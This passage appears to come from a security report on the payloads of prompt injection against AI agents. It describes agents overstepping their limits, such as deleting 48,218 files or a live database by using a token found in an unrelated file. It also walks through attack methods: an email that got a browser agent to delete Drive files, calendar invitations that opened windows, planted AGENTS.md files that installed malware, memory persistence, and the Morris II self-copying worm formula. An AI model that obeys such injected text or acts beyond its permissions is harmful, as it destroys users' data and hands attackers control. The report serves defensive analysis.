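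AWS says the code did no damage because a syntax error stopped it from running. The attacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning and to see whether AWS would admit to poor security. Both accounts may be true, since the syntax error could have been the deliberate defect. Even without the error, the prompt might have failed, because it relied on Amazon Q's command-line program, which some users presumably didn't have, and because the model might have refused. 404 Media, which broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, judged the risk of wiped computers to be low. The attacker told the site that the same access could have caused much more damage.

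An AWS spokesperson said the incident had affected no customer resources. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that this reassurance depends heavily on the attacker not having meant to cause damage. The objection is somewhat unfair, because AWS based its conclusion on an inspection of the code. But it was the attacker's error that protected customers, after AWS's checks had let the code into a public release.

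AWS was also slow to tell people. It published its notice on the evening of 23 July, more than four days after releasing the fixed version and about 11 hours after 404 Media's article. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that if the attacker was testing whether Amazon would own up, AWS failed. The delay mattered because the attacker's code remained on computers that still had version 1.84.0. AWS eventually told customers to remove that version, even though the code couldn't run.

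### A polite email and a Google Drive

*From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Straiker used an email to make a browser agent delete files from Google Drive. The December 2025 demonstration needed no stolen token or altered software. The agent was part of Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The user had connected it to Gmail and Google Drive, so it could read messages and move, rename or delete files.

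The attacker's email looked like a friendly note from a colleague. It asked the reader to organise the Drive, delete loose files or certain file types such as ZIP archives, and then check that everything looked tidy. The user later told the agent to check the email and complete any recent organisation tasks. The agent found the note and deleted real files without asking for confirmation.

Injected and delegated instructions are hard to tell apart in this attack because the user had told the agent to carry out tasks it found in the mailbox. The agent therefore had good reason to treat the email as a to-do list. Its mistake was accepting tasks from a stranger as well as from real colleagues. An agent that checked the sender's address could refuse tasks from outsiders, but it would still accept those sent from a colleague's hijacked account.

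Rousseau attributes the attack's success partly to the email's polite tone, its numbered steps and phrases that handed responsibility to the agent. The evidence for this is thin, because Rousseau gives no success rates and doesn't compare the email with a blunt version. The study Rousseau cites found that politeness changed a chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from deciding whether to delete a file. A simpler explanation is that the email matched the job the user had given the agent.

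The Hacker News (2025) described the attack as wiping a user's entire Google Drive. That is more than the instructions in the example email covered, and the deleted files went to Drive's Trash, where Google normally keeps them for 30 days. The user could restore them during that time, but the loss would become permanent if the user didn't notice or if the agent could also empty the Trash.

### Web pages that tell agents to delete data

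Public web pages also contain instructions to delete data, though most are much cruder. Unit 42 found a page with a hidden instruction telling any AI agent that read it to delete its database. An agent summarising the page would have no reason to touch a database, even if it had access to one, whereas the Comet agent was looking for things to tidy.

Another page that Unit 42 found combined a command to delete the whole file system with the fork bomb described earlier. Its author seems to have wanted to stop AI systems from copying the site, or to sabotage the systems that did. The fork bomb may freeze the computer before the deletion finishes. On a well-configured Linux machine, the agent's account couldn't delete most of the operating system, but it could delete the user's documents.

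Google found several websites with commands meant to make AI assistants delete every file on their users' computers. It thought the example it published was unlikely to succeed, and that most of the people who wrote such commands were running experiments or playing pranks. That seems a fair reading of such blunt text, though Google reports no tests on actual agents.

None of the injected instructions described so far is known to have destroyed a victim's data.

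### Deletions without an attacker

Agents have destroyed data by accident, with no injection or attacker involved. The cases below help show what agents' permissions allow, though they are poor evidence of how often an injection would succeed. An agent that can delete a database by mistake could also delete it by following an instruction on a web page.

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project that analysed historical stock options data. The developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The account comes from a Reddit post that the developer later removed, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

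The test copy contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent wrote the faulty cleanup script itself. A folder check can fail in the same way during an attack if it looks only at the written path and not at where its links lead.

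The agent also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. The developer couldn't recover the history because it was on the same computer and there was no remote copy. The agent deleted about 468 files a second, so someone who took 15 seconds to notice and stop it would already have lost about 7,000 files.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane, the company's founder, says the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, removed the database and the backups attached to its storage volume in nine seconds.

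The agent had been working on a problem in a test environment and found an access token in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF quotes Crane's explanation that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane didn't know that it could also delete storage, including the live database and its backups.

The agent used Railway's programming interface, which carried out such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them, while Railway's website delayed them for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and began reviewing the permissions its tokens carry.

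Cases like these are fairly common. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data security products, counted 188 cases in which an agent caused damage without an attacker. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) mentions an agent that removed 87 database tables after a warning about the database's structure. Madden, who writes for the database software company Prisma, argues that these are failures of tools rather than agents, because the tools let one mistaken request do so much harm. Prisma sells such tools and so has an interest in this argument, but it applies well to injections. A database that requires separate approval to drop 87 tables will require it whether the request came from an agent's mistake or a hostile email.

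### Checks before a deletion

A confirmation prompt can stop a deletion if it appears rarely and gives the user enough information. Asking about each file is impractical for large jobs. If the developer with the test copy had spent two seconds approving each of the 48,218 deletions, it would have taken almost 27 hours. One prompt for the whole job would be more useful if it gave the number of files and their real locations. Many people would stop to read a prompt such as "Delete 48,218 files, including 48,000 outside the test folder?"

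Rousseau recommends requiring explicit approval before a browser agent deletes many files, empties the Trash or renames files in bulk. The software that performs the deletion should write the approval prompt, because an injected instruction can tell the agent to describe the job as routine tidying. The agent could still do small jobs by itself, so an attacker could try to spread a large deletion over many small requests. Counting deletions over the whole day would make that harder.

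A dry run lists what a command would delete without deleting anything. It is a good way to catch mistakes, but it can have the same fault as the command. A dry run of the faulty cleanup script might have listed the live files under paths that seemed to be inside the test copy. The length of the list would have been a better warning than the paths. During an attack, a person or separate software has to review the list, because the agent that accepted the injected instruction is likely to accept the list too.

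*cc-janitor*, a small program for tidying Claude Code's settings and stored files, combines a dry run with confirmation and an undo function. Its commands change nothing unless the user has agreed in conversation and a particular setting is switched on. This is a sensible protection against accidents but a weaker one against injection, because an agent with a shell may itself be able to switch the setting on.

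### Ways to undo a deletion

With soft deletion, the service hides the data for a fixed time before erasing it, as Google Drive's Trash and Railway's 48-hour delay do. The owner can recover everything if someone notices before the time runs out. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff find out at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, so a 48-hour delay would have expired but a seven-day delay would have saved the data. For soft deletion to protect the data, the agent must also lack permission to erase it early.

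Snapshots record the state of a disk or database at one moment. They are quick to restore, and companies can take them every few minutes. But they often belong to the same cloud account as the original, so an agent may be able to delete both. Madden mentions an agent that deleted a hosted database and its snapshots, and PocketOS's agent deleted the volume and its attached backups.

A backup is much safer if the agent has no credentials that can change it. Suppose two copies each have a 1% chance of destruction in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is

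0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If one token can delete both copies, misuse of that token is enough to lose both, and the chance may be close to one in 100. A second copy under the same token still helps if a disk fails, but it adds little protection against an injected instruction.

This kind of separation helped William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, in November 2026. Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent deleted a syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude restored them from the version history in Dropbox, a file storage service. The earlier versions were on Dropbox's servers, where the agent couldn't alter them. Synchronisation alone wouldn't have been enough, because it copies deletions to every device.

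Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased months of editing, and the show couldn't air. Owners need to practise restoring a backup before they depend on it.

A backup can't restore work done after it was made. If a company backs up its data every 24 hours, a deletion at a random time destroys an average of 12 hours of work, and at worst almost 24. Hourly backups reduce the average to 30 minutes. Subtle corruption is harder to deal with than deletion because people may take weeks to notice it. If an agent slightly changes customer records and nobody notices for 40 days, a company that keeps daily backups for 30 days will have the false records in every backup. Keeping a few older copies, perhaps one a month for a year, is a cheap way to reduce this risk.

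### Why theft is harder to reverse

An owner can reverse a deletion by finding one intact copy of the data. Restoring a database doesn't undo a theft, because the attacker still has a copy. The owner can't check how many more copies the attacker has made, and the attacker may keep the data even after promising to delete it.

Deletion can still be as harmful as theft. Some of PocketOS's customers couldn't run their businesses without its software, so the outage hurt them even though the data was recovered. A hospital that loses its records for a day may harm patients before it can restore the records. If no copy exists, the deletion is as permanent as theft.

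Some thefts are also partly reversible. A company can cancel a stolen access token to prevent further use and issue a new one, but it can't cancel or replace a customer's medical history or home address.

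## What other effects are there, and how are payloads combined?

An injected instruction can also make a system spend money, mislead its user, operate a physical device or install ordinary malware. Attackers can build longer attacks, in which one instruction fetches another, stays in memory, waits for a trigger or copies itself to other users. Some researchers call such prompts "promptware" and treat them as a kind of malware.

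### Payments and false output

An attacker who wants to take money needs an agent that can make payments or change who receives them, like the invoice agents in Alhindi's test. Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public contest in which people paid to send the agent messages and tried to win its funds. The 482nd attempt succeeded when the sender posed as an administrator. Because the attacker was the user, the case shows that a model's refusals are a weak safeguard for funds, but it doesn't show that instructions on a stranger's web page could make an agent send money.

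Brodt and colleagues also cite AIXBT, a cryptocurrency bot that lost about $100,000 in March 2025. It may be a poor example because one of the two news reports they cite attributes the loss to someone getting into the bot's control dashboard.

An attack can also succeed by changing what the model tells the user, without moving money or data. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis. Another invitation made it recommend a fundraising project, with a link, when the user thanked it. The same method could direct people to a fake login page, and they may trust a link from their assistant more than one in an unexpected email.

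False output can do more damage when it is code. In a 2025 demonstration that Brodt and colleagues cite, the security firm Trail of Bits used a GitHub issue to make Copilot add a backdoor (a hidden way into the program) that could pass human review.

### Opening windows with a calendar invitation

Nassi and colleagues also used invitations to control home devices. They tested Gemini, Google's AI assistant, on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needs the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation, and puts the instructions in the meeting title.

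Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, planned each task and called specialised agents for email, the calendar or home devices. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's context was private. The calendar agent that read the attacker's title therefore couldn't open a window itself.

But it did pass the title back to the orchestrator in the list of meetings. The title contained instructions for the orchestrator to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then call the home agent. When the user thanked Gemini for the list, it opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation.

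The delay helps the attacker get around a common safeguard. Some systems don't let an agent change its plan while it is processing outside material. By the time the user says "thanks" and unknowingly triggers the payload, the system is handling a new message from the user, and the attacker's text is already in the conversation.

On Android phones, the same technique could open other apps. One invitation started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. Another opened a web page, which revealed the phone's approximate location through its IP address and started downloading a file.

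Nassi and colleagues report 14 attack scenarios, though they only describe how one of them, a worm, could work, and for disinformation they rely on an earlier demonstration by another researcher. They rated each scenario by combining its impact with its likelihood. Likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. For most of the attacks this gives

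(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which counts as "very likely" on their scale. But none of the six scores measures how often the attack works, and the paper gives no success rates. The result is better understood as a measure of how easy the attack is to attempt.

The paper reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 scenarios it lists are in that range, which is 71%. The higher figure probably includes video streaming twice, since the researchers demonstrated it through both an invitation and an email.

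The researchers estimated that a combination of defences would reduce the likelihood score to about 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for "unlikely". They based this on their judgement of how much harder an attack would become, not on new tests. After receiving the findings in February 2025, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter checks on web addresses and better detection of injected text, then tested these defences against the original prompts and many variations. It reported that the defences worked but gave no numbers. Its statement also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's live product.

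### Instruction files that install malware

An attacker may gain most from a payload that installs ordinary malware, because once the malware is running, it works without the model and fixing the model won't remove it. Brodt and colleagues list attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and on Devin, a coding agent, in which injected text led the agent to run a conventional remote-control program.

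Coding agents are good targets because they routinely install software and read instruction files. When an agent starts in a folder, it looks for a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where developers explain how to build and test their project. Developers want the agent to follow this file, so an attacker who can plant one needs little wording to override the agent's other instructions.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file planted on a customer's computer. A coding agent started in the Downloads folder, read an AGENTS.md file there and tried to install a known malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the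 end, presented the package as a tool to set up before starting the user's task.

Nobody knows how the file reached the computer. Forever Security showed that a web page could have put it there, because a page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name. The researchers then tested the attacker's actual file on an isolated machine, where OpenAI's Codex fetched and ran the malware. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that Codex obeyed in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half.

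The attack works only if someone starts an agent in Downloads, which about half of Forever Security's customers had done. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The success rates come from an agent that found the file in its starting folder, so they don't apply to text on an ordinary web page.

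In a related attack, the attacker exploits existing instructions instead of writing new ones. Many software companies publish a file called llms.txt, which tells AI agents how to use their products and often which packages to install. If a package named in the file doesn't exist, or its web domain has expired, anyone can register the name and put malware there.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes how researchers at an Israeli startup searched 6,214 domains of large companies and defence contractors for such files. Of the 8,265 files they found, 120 pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain. The researchers registered a few of these names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when someone ran them.

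The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Within an hour, the researchers received one from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Records of the programs that had started each installation showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents involved. The researchers also found one case in which someone had already used the trick to spread real malware.

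These were real installations on company machines, which makes them stronger evidence than a laboratory test. But the researchers couldn't count the agents that read a file and ignored the instruction, so they couldn't calculate a success rate. Most of these files may never be read. Common Crawl, which archives the public web, cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests.

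### Fetching and remembering instructions

An injected instruction can make an AI agent fetch the rest of an attack from elsewhere. Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated this in June 2026 with a GitHub repository that contained no obvious malware. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* explains that routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch a payload stored in the internet's system for looking up domain names. Running the payload gave the attacker remote access to the developer's machine. A scan of the repository alone could easily have missed the attack.

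Fetching also lets an attacker change the payload later. In the ZombAI demonstration from October 2024, a web page made ChatGPT save to its long-term memory an instruction to keep checking GitHub issues that the attacker controlled and follow any new commands there. The attacker could then give the victim's assistant a different task every day.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways an instruction can persist after a conversation ends. It can remain in an email or document and take effect again whenever the software retrieves it. Or it can enter the assistant's saved memory, which the software adds to every conversation whatever the user asks.

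The first kind depends on chance, but the instruction is more likely to be retrieved at least once as the user asks more questions. Suppose a planted email has a 2% chance of retrieval for each question, and the user asks 20 questions a day. The chance that the model reads it at least once is 33% on the first day (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 94% within a week (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰). With saved memory, the model reads the instruction every time, though it may still not follow it. Deleting the original web page or email doesn't remove the instruction from memory, so the user has to find and delete the saved copy too.

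### Prompts that copy themselves

An instruction can spread if it makes the model copy it into output that another model later reads, as in the email demonstration by Greshake and colleagues. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested the idea more thoroughly with Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

They describe a self-copying prompt with a formula. Let G be the model, and let ∥ join pieces of text together. Then

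G(a ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ b) → a′ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ p ∥ b′

Here a, b, a′ and b′ are harmless text, j is the override wording, r is the instruction to copy the prompt, and m is the request for the harmful action. The output contains j, r and m again, along with p, the result of the action. When another model reads this output, the process can repeat.

In Morris II, the payload was a list of private details from the victim's other emails. The assistant stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when it drafted a new one. If it retrieved the attacker's email, the draft would contain the private details and a copy of the attacker's prompt. Once the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant would store the prompt too.

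To avoid releasing a worm, the researchers built their own assistant, mostly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. They gave it 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public, and added the worm to each mailbox. With 20 emails in the context window, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts contained both stolen details and a complete copy of the worm's prompt. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from only a subject line.

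The 20% figure depends heavily on mailbox size. If the assistant retrieves 20 of about 100 emails for each draft, an email chosen at random has a 20% chance of being among them. In a mailbox of 20,000 emails, that chance would be 0.1%. An attacker could improve the odds by covering many topics in one long email, as Aim Labs did in EchoLeak, but Morris II didn't test this.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how well the prompt survived repeated copying by passing it through chains of 20 simulated employees, always including it among the retrieved emails. More than 90% of outputs contained the full prompt and stolen details up to the 11th step, but the share fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many emails were in the context window. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt almost every time at the 20th step, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen to 64%.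 The test counted only exact copies, so it may have missed altered versions that would still have worked.

Morris II is a poor way to steal data for profit. The details go to whomever the victim is emailing, so the attacker receives nothing unless they are that person. Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as embarrassing people. The copied prompt was also visible in the draft, so a user who read the draft before sending it would probably notice.

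*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study shows such a worm is feasible but does not show that one has spread through public email.

Copying makes the worm easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of normal cases. At that rate, an assistant that drafts 200 emails a day would trigger about three false alarms daily.

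Newer worms target agents that can act without a person sending each message, so they don't need someone to send the draft, as Morris II does. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes one that spreads among installations of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and criticises Morris II for using a simplified test system. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another that spreads between different agent frameworks and persists in their files, with no human involvement.

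In June 2026, a real worm called Miasma placed files in GitHub repositories that coding tools, including Claude Code, would run automatically. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a 4.3-megabyte program, so Miasma was conventional malware that used AI tools as a way in. In the experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a model instead runs the attack and chooses how to break into each computer.

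### The seven stages of promptware

Security teams often describe an attack as a kill chain, a series of stages that a defender can try to interrupt. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to attacks on language models. They define promptware as prompts that behave like malware by abusing an application's context, permissions and functions.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | A meeting title in a calendar |
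| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its limits | The role-play in Morris II |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what data and tools it can reach | A 2024 attack on a test application |
| Persistence | The text survives for later use | An instruction in ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | The system fetches new orders from the attacker | ZombAI's GitHub issues |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, apps or users | Morris II's copied emails |
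| Actions on objective | The system carries out the payload | Opening a window |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Reconnaissance comes later than in a conventional attack, because the model can explore the system for the attacker after the injected text enters it. Command and control requires persistence, since something must remain in the system to receive new instructions.

Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table of individual cases lists 22 that involved four or more stages: none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. Their abstract gives the total as at least 21, and their introduction gives it as at least 15, which seems to count only the cases from 2025 and early 2026. None of the 36 involved more than five stages.

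The review concludes that attacks have become more elaborate. That is probably true of what researchers can demonstrate, since assistants now have memories and many more tools. The review is weaker evidence about what criminals do, because it selects prominent cases and most of them are demonstrations. Nassi co-wrote the review and the research behind three of its nine five-stage cases, including Morris II and the calendar attacks.

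The scoring also defines persistence loosely. EchoLeak counts as persistent because the attacker's email stays in the mailbox, as any email does. If waiting in a mailbox or document for retrieval did not count, the number of cases with at least four stages would fall from 22 to 17. Even with this loose scoring, only one of the 36 cases involved reconnaissance, and only ZombAI and Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, used prompts for command and control.

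### Is promptware really malware?

The main argument for comparing these attacks to malware is that the kill chain draws attention to steps after the injection where a defence could work. A company that thinks of the problem only as prompt injection may put all its effort into keeping hostile text out. If an attack needs five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A control that blocks half the attempts at any one step reduces this to 16%.

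One objection to comparing injected prompts with malware is that malware does what its author programmed, whereas a prompt may do nothing or something unexpected. In February 2026 an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw targeted seven open-source projects. According to the security blog jankesec, Claude blocked the attacker's attempt to inject instructions through a CLAUDE.md file, but conventional techniques succeeded against at least four of the other projects.

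Uncertainty also makes a prompt harder to analyse than a program. An analyst can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and usually get a good idea of what it does, but a prompt that fails in one test may work on the next attempt, in another application or with a different model.

Conventional malware can be unreliable too. WannaCry is still classed as malware even though its exploit mostly failed or crashed the machine on Windows XP. Malware also depends on its host, since a malicious spreadsheet macro can't run without a spreadsheet program. And an attack may need an unreliable step to work only once. Snyk describes how the title of a GitHub issue could make an AI agent used by the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, install an attacker's package. Only this step depended on a model following injected text. The package could then steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software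 and let the attacker send a malicious update to its users.

A more serious problem is that promptware is defined as a prompt engineered to do harm. The llms.txt files don't fit that definition, because the people who wrote them meant the instructions to be helpful and the danger came from whoever later registered the missing name. The term can also make minor attacks sound worse than they are, because it covers both a meeting title that makes an assistant recommend a fundraising project and a prompt that lets an attacker send commands for months.

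Morris II and ZombAI can reasonably be called malware, because they can spread or receive new commands much as older malware does. The term is less helpful for a one-sentence instruction telling an agent to delete a folder, because the instruction's effect depends on the application. A security team that finds such a prompt has to check which applications read it and what those applications were allowed to do.

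## Which payloads appear in real attacks, and how often do they work?

Most instructions planted for AI systems on public web pages tell them to produce useless output or to leave a site's content alone. Very few tell them to delete or steal data. Models seldom follow these instructions, but attacks that specialists write to test agents have often worked much better, especially with repeated attempts. Researchers have found real attempts by criminals but hardly any confirmed losses.

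### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive of public web pages.

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injected text, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. A search for these phrases produced 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Checking the matches left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. About one in 124,000 of the pages searched contained an injection that this method could recognise.

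Another 3,312 injections came from Censys and Shodan, search engines that catalogue machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The researchers found these by searching for the phrases themselves, so only the Common Crawl figures are evidence of how common injections are.

Much of the wording is copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. The most frequent template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Some templates are concentrated on very few hosts, such as a request for a story that appears 1,463 times on only two. An instruction to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely is much more widespread, appearing 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts in the dataset. This is an overload payload, though an ordinary limit on reply length would stop it quickly.

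In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had submitted to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments. Most authors were therefore addressing AI systems that visit their own sites.

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Many others were in comments in the page's code, or in text too small or faint to read. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible to someone opening the page. The instructions also tend to stay in place for a long time. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

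### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by apparent purpose. One injection can have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
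| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improving someone's reputation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.08% | 10 |

Requests for meaningless output, such as random numbers or repeated nonsense, make up 8,469 of the 8,894 disruptive injections. Some are for enough text to fill the context window, so this category includes both overload payloads and ones that only spoil the answer.

Disruption, which the paper calls offensive, is hard to separate from data protection, which it calls defensive. One of its examples of data protection combines a request for random numbers with a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site agrees to put all their intellectual property in the public domain. Whoever wrote this presumably wanted to keep scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) away and used a disruptive request to do it. Therefore, 8,894 is a poor estimate of the number of attacks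 on innocent users.

Within the disruption category, 157 injections on 24 hosts contained commands, about 1% of the full set. Examples include instructions to remove all the tables from a database or to delete files with administrator rights. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted only the system prompt and four targeted secrets such as API keys. One of the 13 told the model to email its prompt to an outside address.

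The attempts to influence reputation were more practical. Some pages contained instructions for AI systems to cite the page as the authoritative source on its subject or to write only positive reviews. In 48 cases, the text promoted a job candidate. One of these included instructions to give the candidate full marks in every category and take five points off everyone else.

Most of the injections meant to identify bots ask an AI model to include a set phrase in its reply, so that a recruiter, for example, can spot an application written by AI. Another 598 are honeypots, which try to make an agent reveal itself through its actions. One tells the agent to request a web page and include its model's name and the answer to a sum in the address. ShadowLeak used the same technique to steal an employee's details.

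If a honeypot's server receives the right sum, its operator has good evidence that an AI system followed an injected instruction on a live site. Logs from such honeypots would measure success better than a count of planted texts, but the study doesn't include these logs.

Nearly all the injections (99%) try to replace the model's task. The share is this high partly because the study searched for phrases about disregarding instructions. That search would have missed the polite email that made Comet delete files from Google Drive, even if the email had been on a public web page. It could also miss injections that are in other languages, use disguised wording, appear inside images, sit behind a login or are shown only to AI visitors. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

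### Whether models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injected prompts by asking 13 models to summarise a page on which each prompt appeared. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the HTML code, the server's raw response including its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser would render it. In each of the 5,200 trials, they checked whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

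| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed (size not public) | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The models followed the instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it five times in 800 trials, and neither is among the newest models now. The difference between medium and large models is also based on few cases (12 and 14), so it is weak evidence that larger models are worse.

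Models followed the instruction most often when they received the page as plain text, in 3.9% of trials, compared with 1.1% for HTML or a snapshot and 0.2% for the raw response. Small models reached 8.0% on plain text. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code helps a model recognise that a passage is hidden, and that without it the passage looks like any other sentence on the page.

Many trials with the longer forms failed altogether, mainly because the page didn't fit in the model's context window. The error rate was 20.3% for HTML and 25.8% for raw responses, compared with 0.7% for plain text. The researchers warn that low compliance on these forms may therefore reflect failure more than resistance. But if the failed trials are left out, the HTML rate rises only to

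1.1% ÷ (1 − 0.203) ≈ 1.4%

and the raw-response rate to about 0.3%. Errors therefore explain little of the difference from plain text.

The 3.9% for plain text may be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes its headers, comments and metadata, where most of the injections were. If some of the 100 prompts were in those places, the model never received them in the plain-text trials, but those trials still counted as failures for the attacker. The 3.9% would then combine the chance that a model reads the text with the chance that it follows it, which the earlier formula separates.

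In six trials, the model recognised the injected instruction and warned about it but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

These trials tested models that summarised text and had no tools, so a model that followed an injected instruction could write nonsense or a false summary, but it couldn't delete a file or send an email. An agent with tools might be more or less likely to obey the same text, and any harm would depend on its permissions.

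Even so, the figures give a rough idea of the risk from ordinary browsing. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and a closed model follows 0.6% of them, it would follow about one per 20 million pages it reads. A small model reading plain text follows 8.0%, or about one per 1.5 million pages. Most of those instructions would only be requests for nonsense.

How often an agent encounters an injection also depends on which pages it reads. Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular sites, but job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some popular ones. A recruiter's agent, for example, reads pages written by people who have a reason to influence it. An attacker can also email an injection to an agent's owner instead of waiting for the agent to find a page.

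### Why other surveys give different shares

Other surveys found that destructive payloads were more common. In Unit 42's own monitoring data, 28.6% of the injections aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation. The share aimed at destroying data is about 14 times the share of injections in the Common Crawl study that carried commands.

Google also used Common Crawl, but it compared several monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. It searched for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and then reviewed the results by hand. It found many pranks and attempts to keep AI away, as well as some sites trying to get assistants to recommend their business. Some authors were trying to be helpful and only wanted AI summaries of their pages to include relevant context.

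Malicious cases in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases, so it is hard to know how much this matters. A rise from 25 to 33, for example, could easily be chance. Google found only a few crude attempts at data theft, and no significant use of the advanced theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

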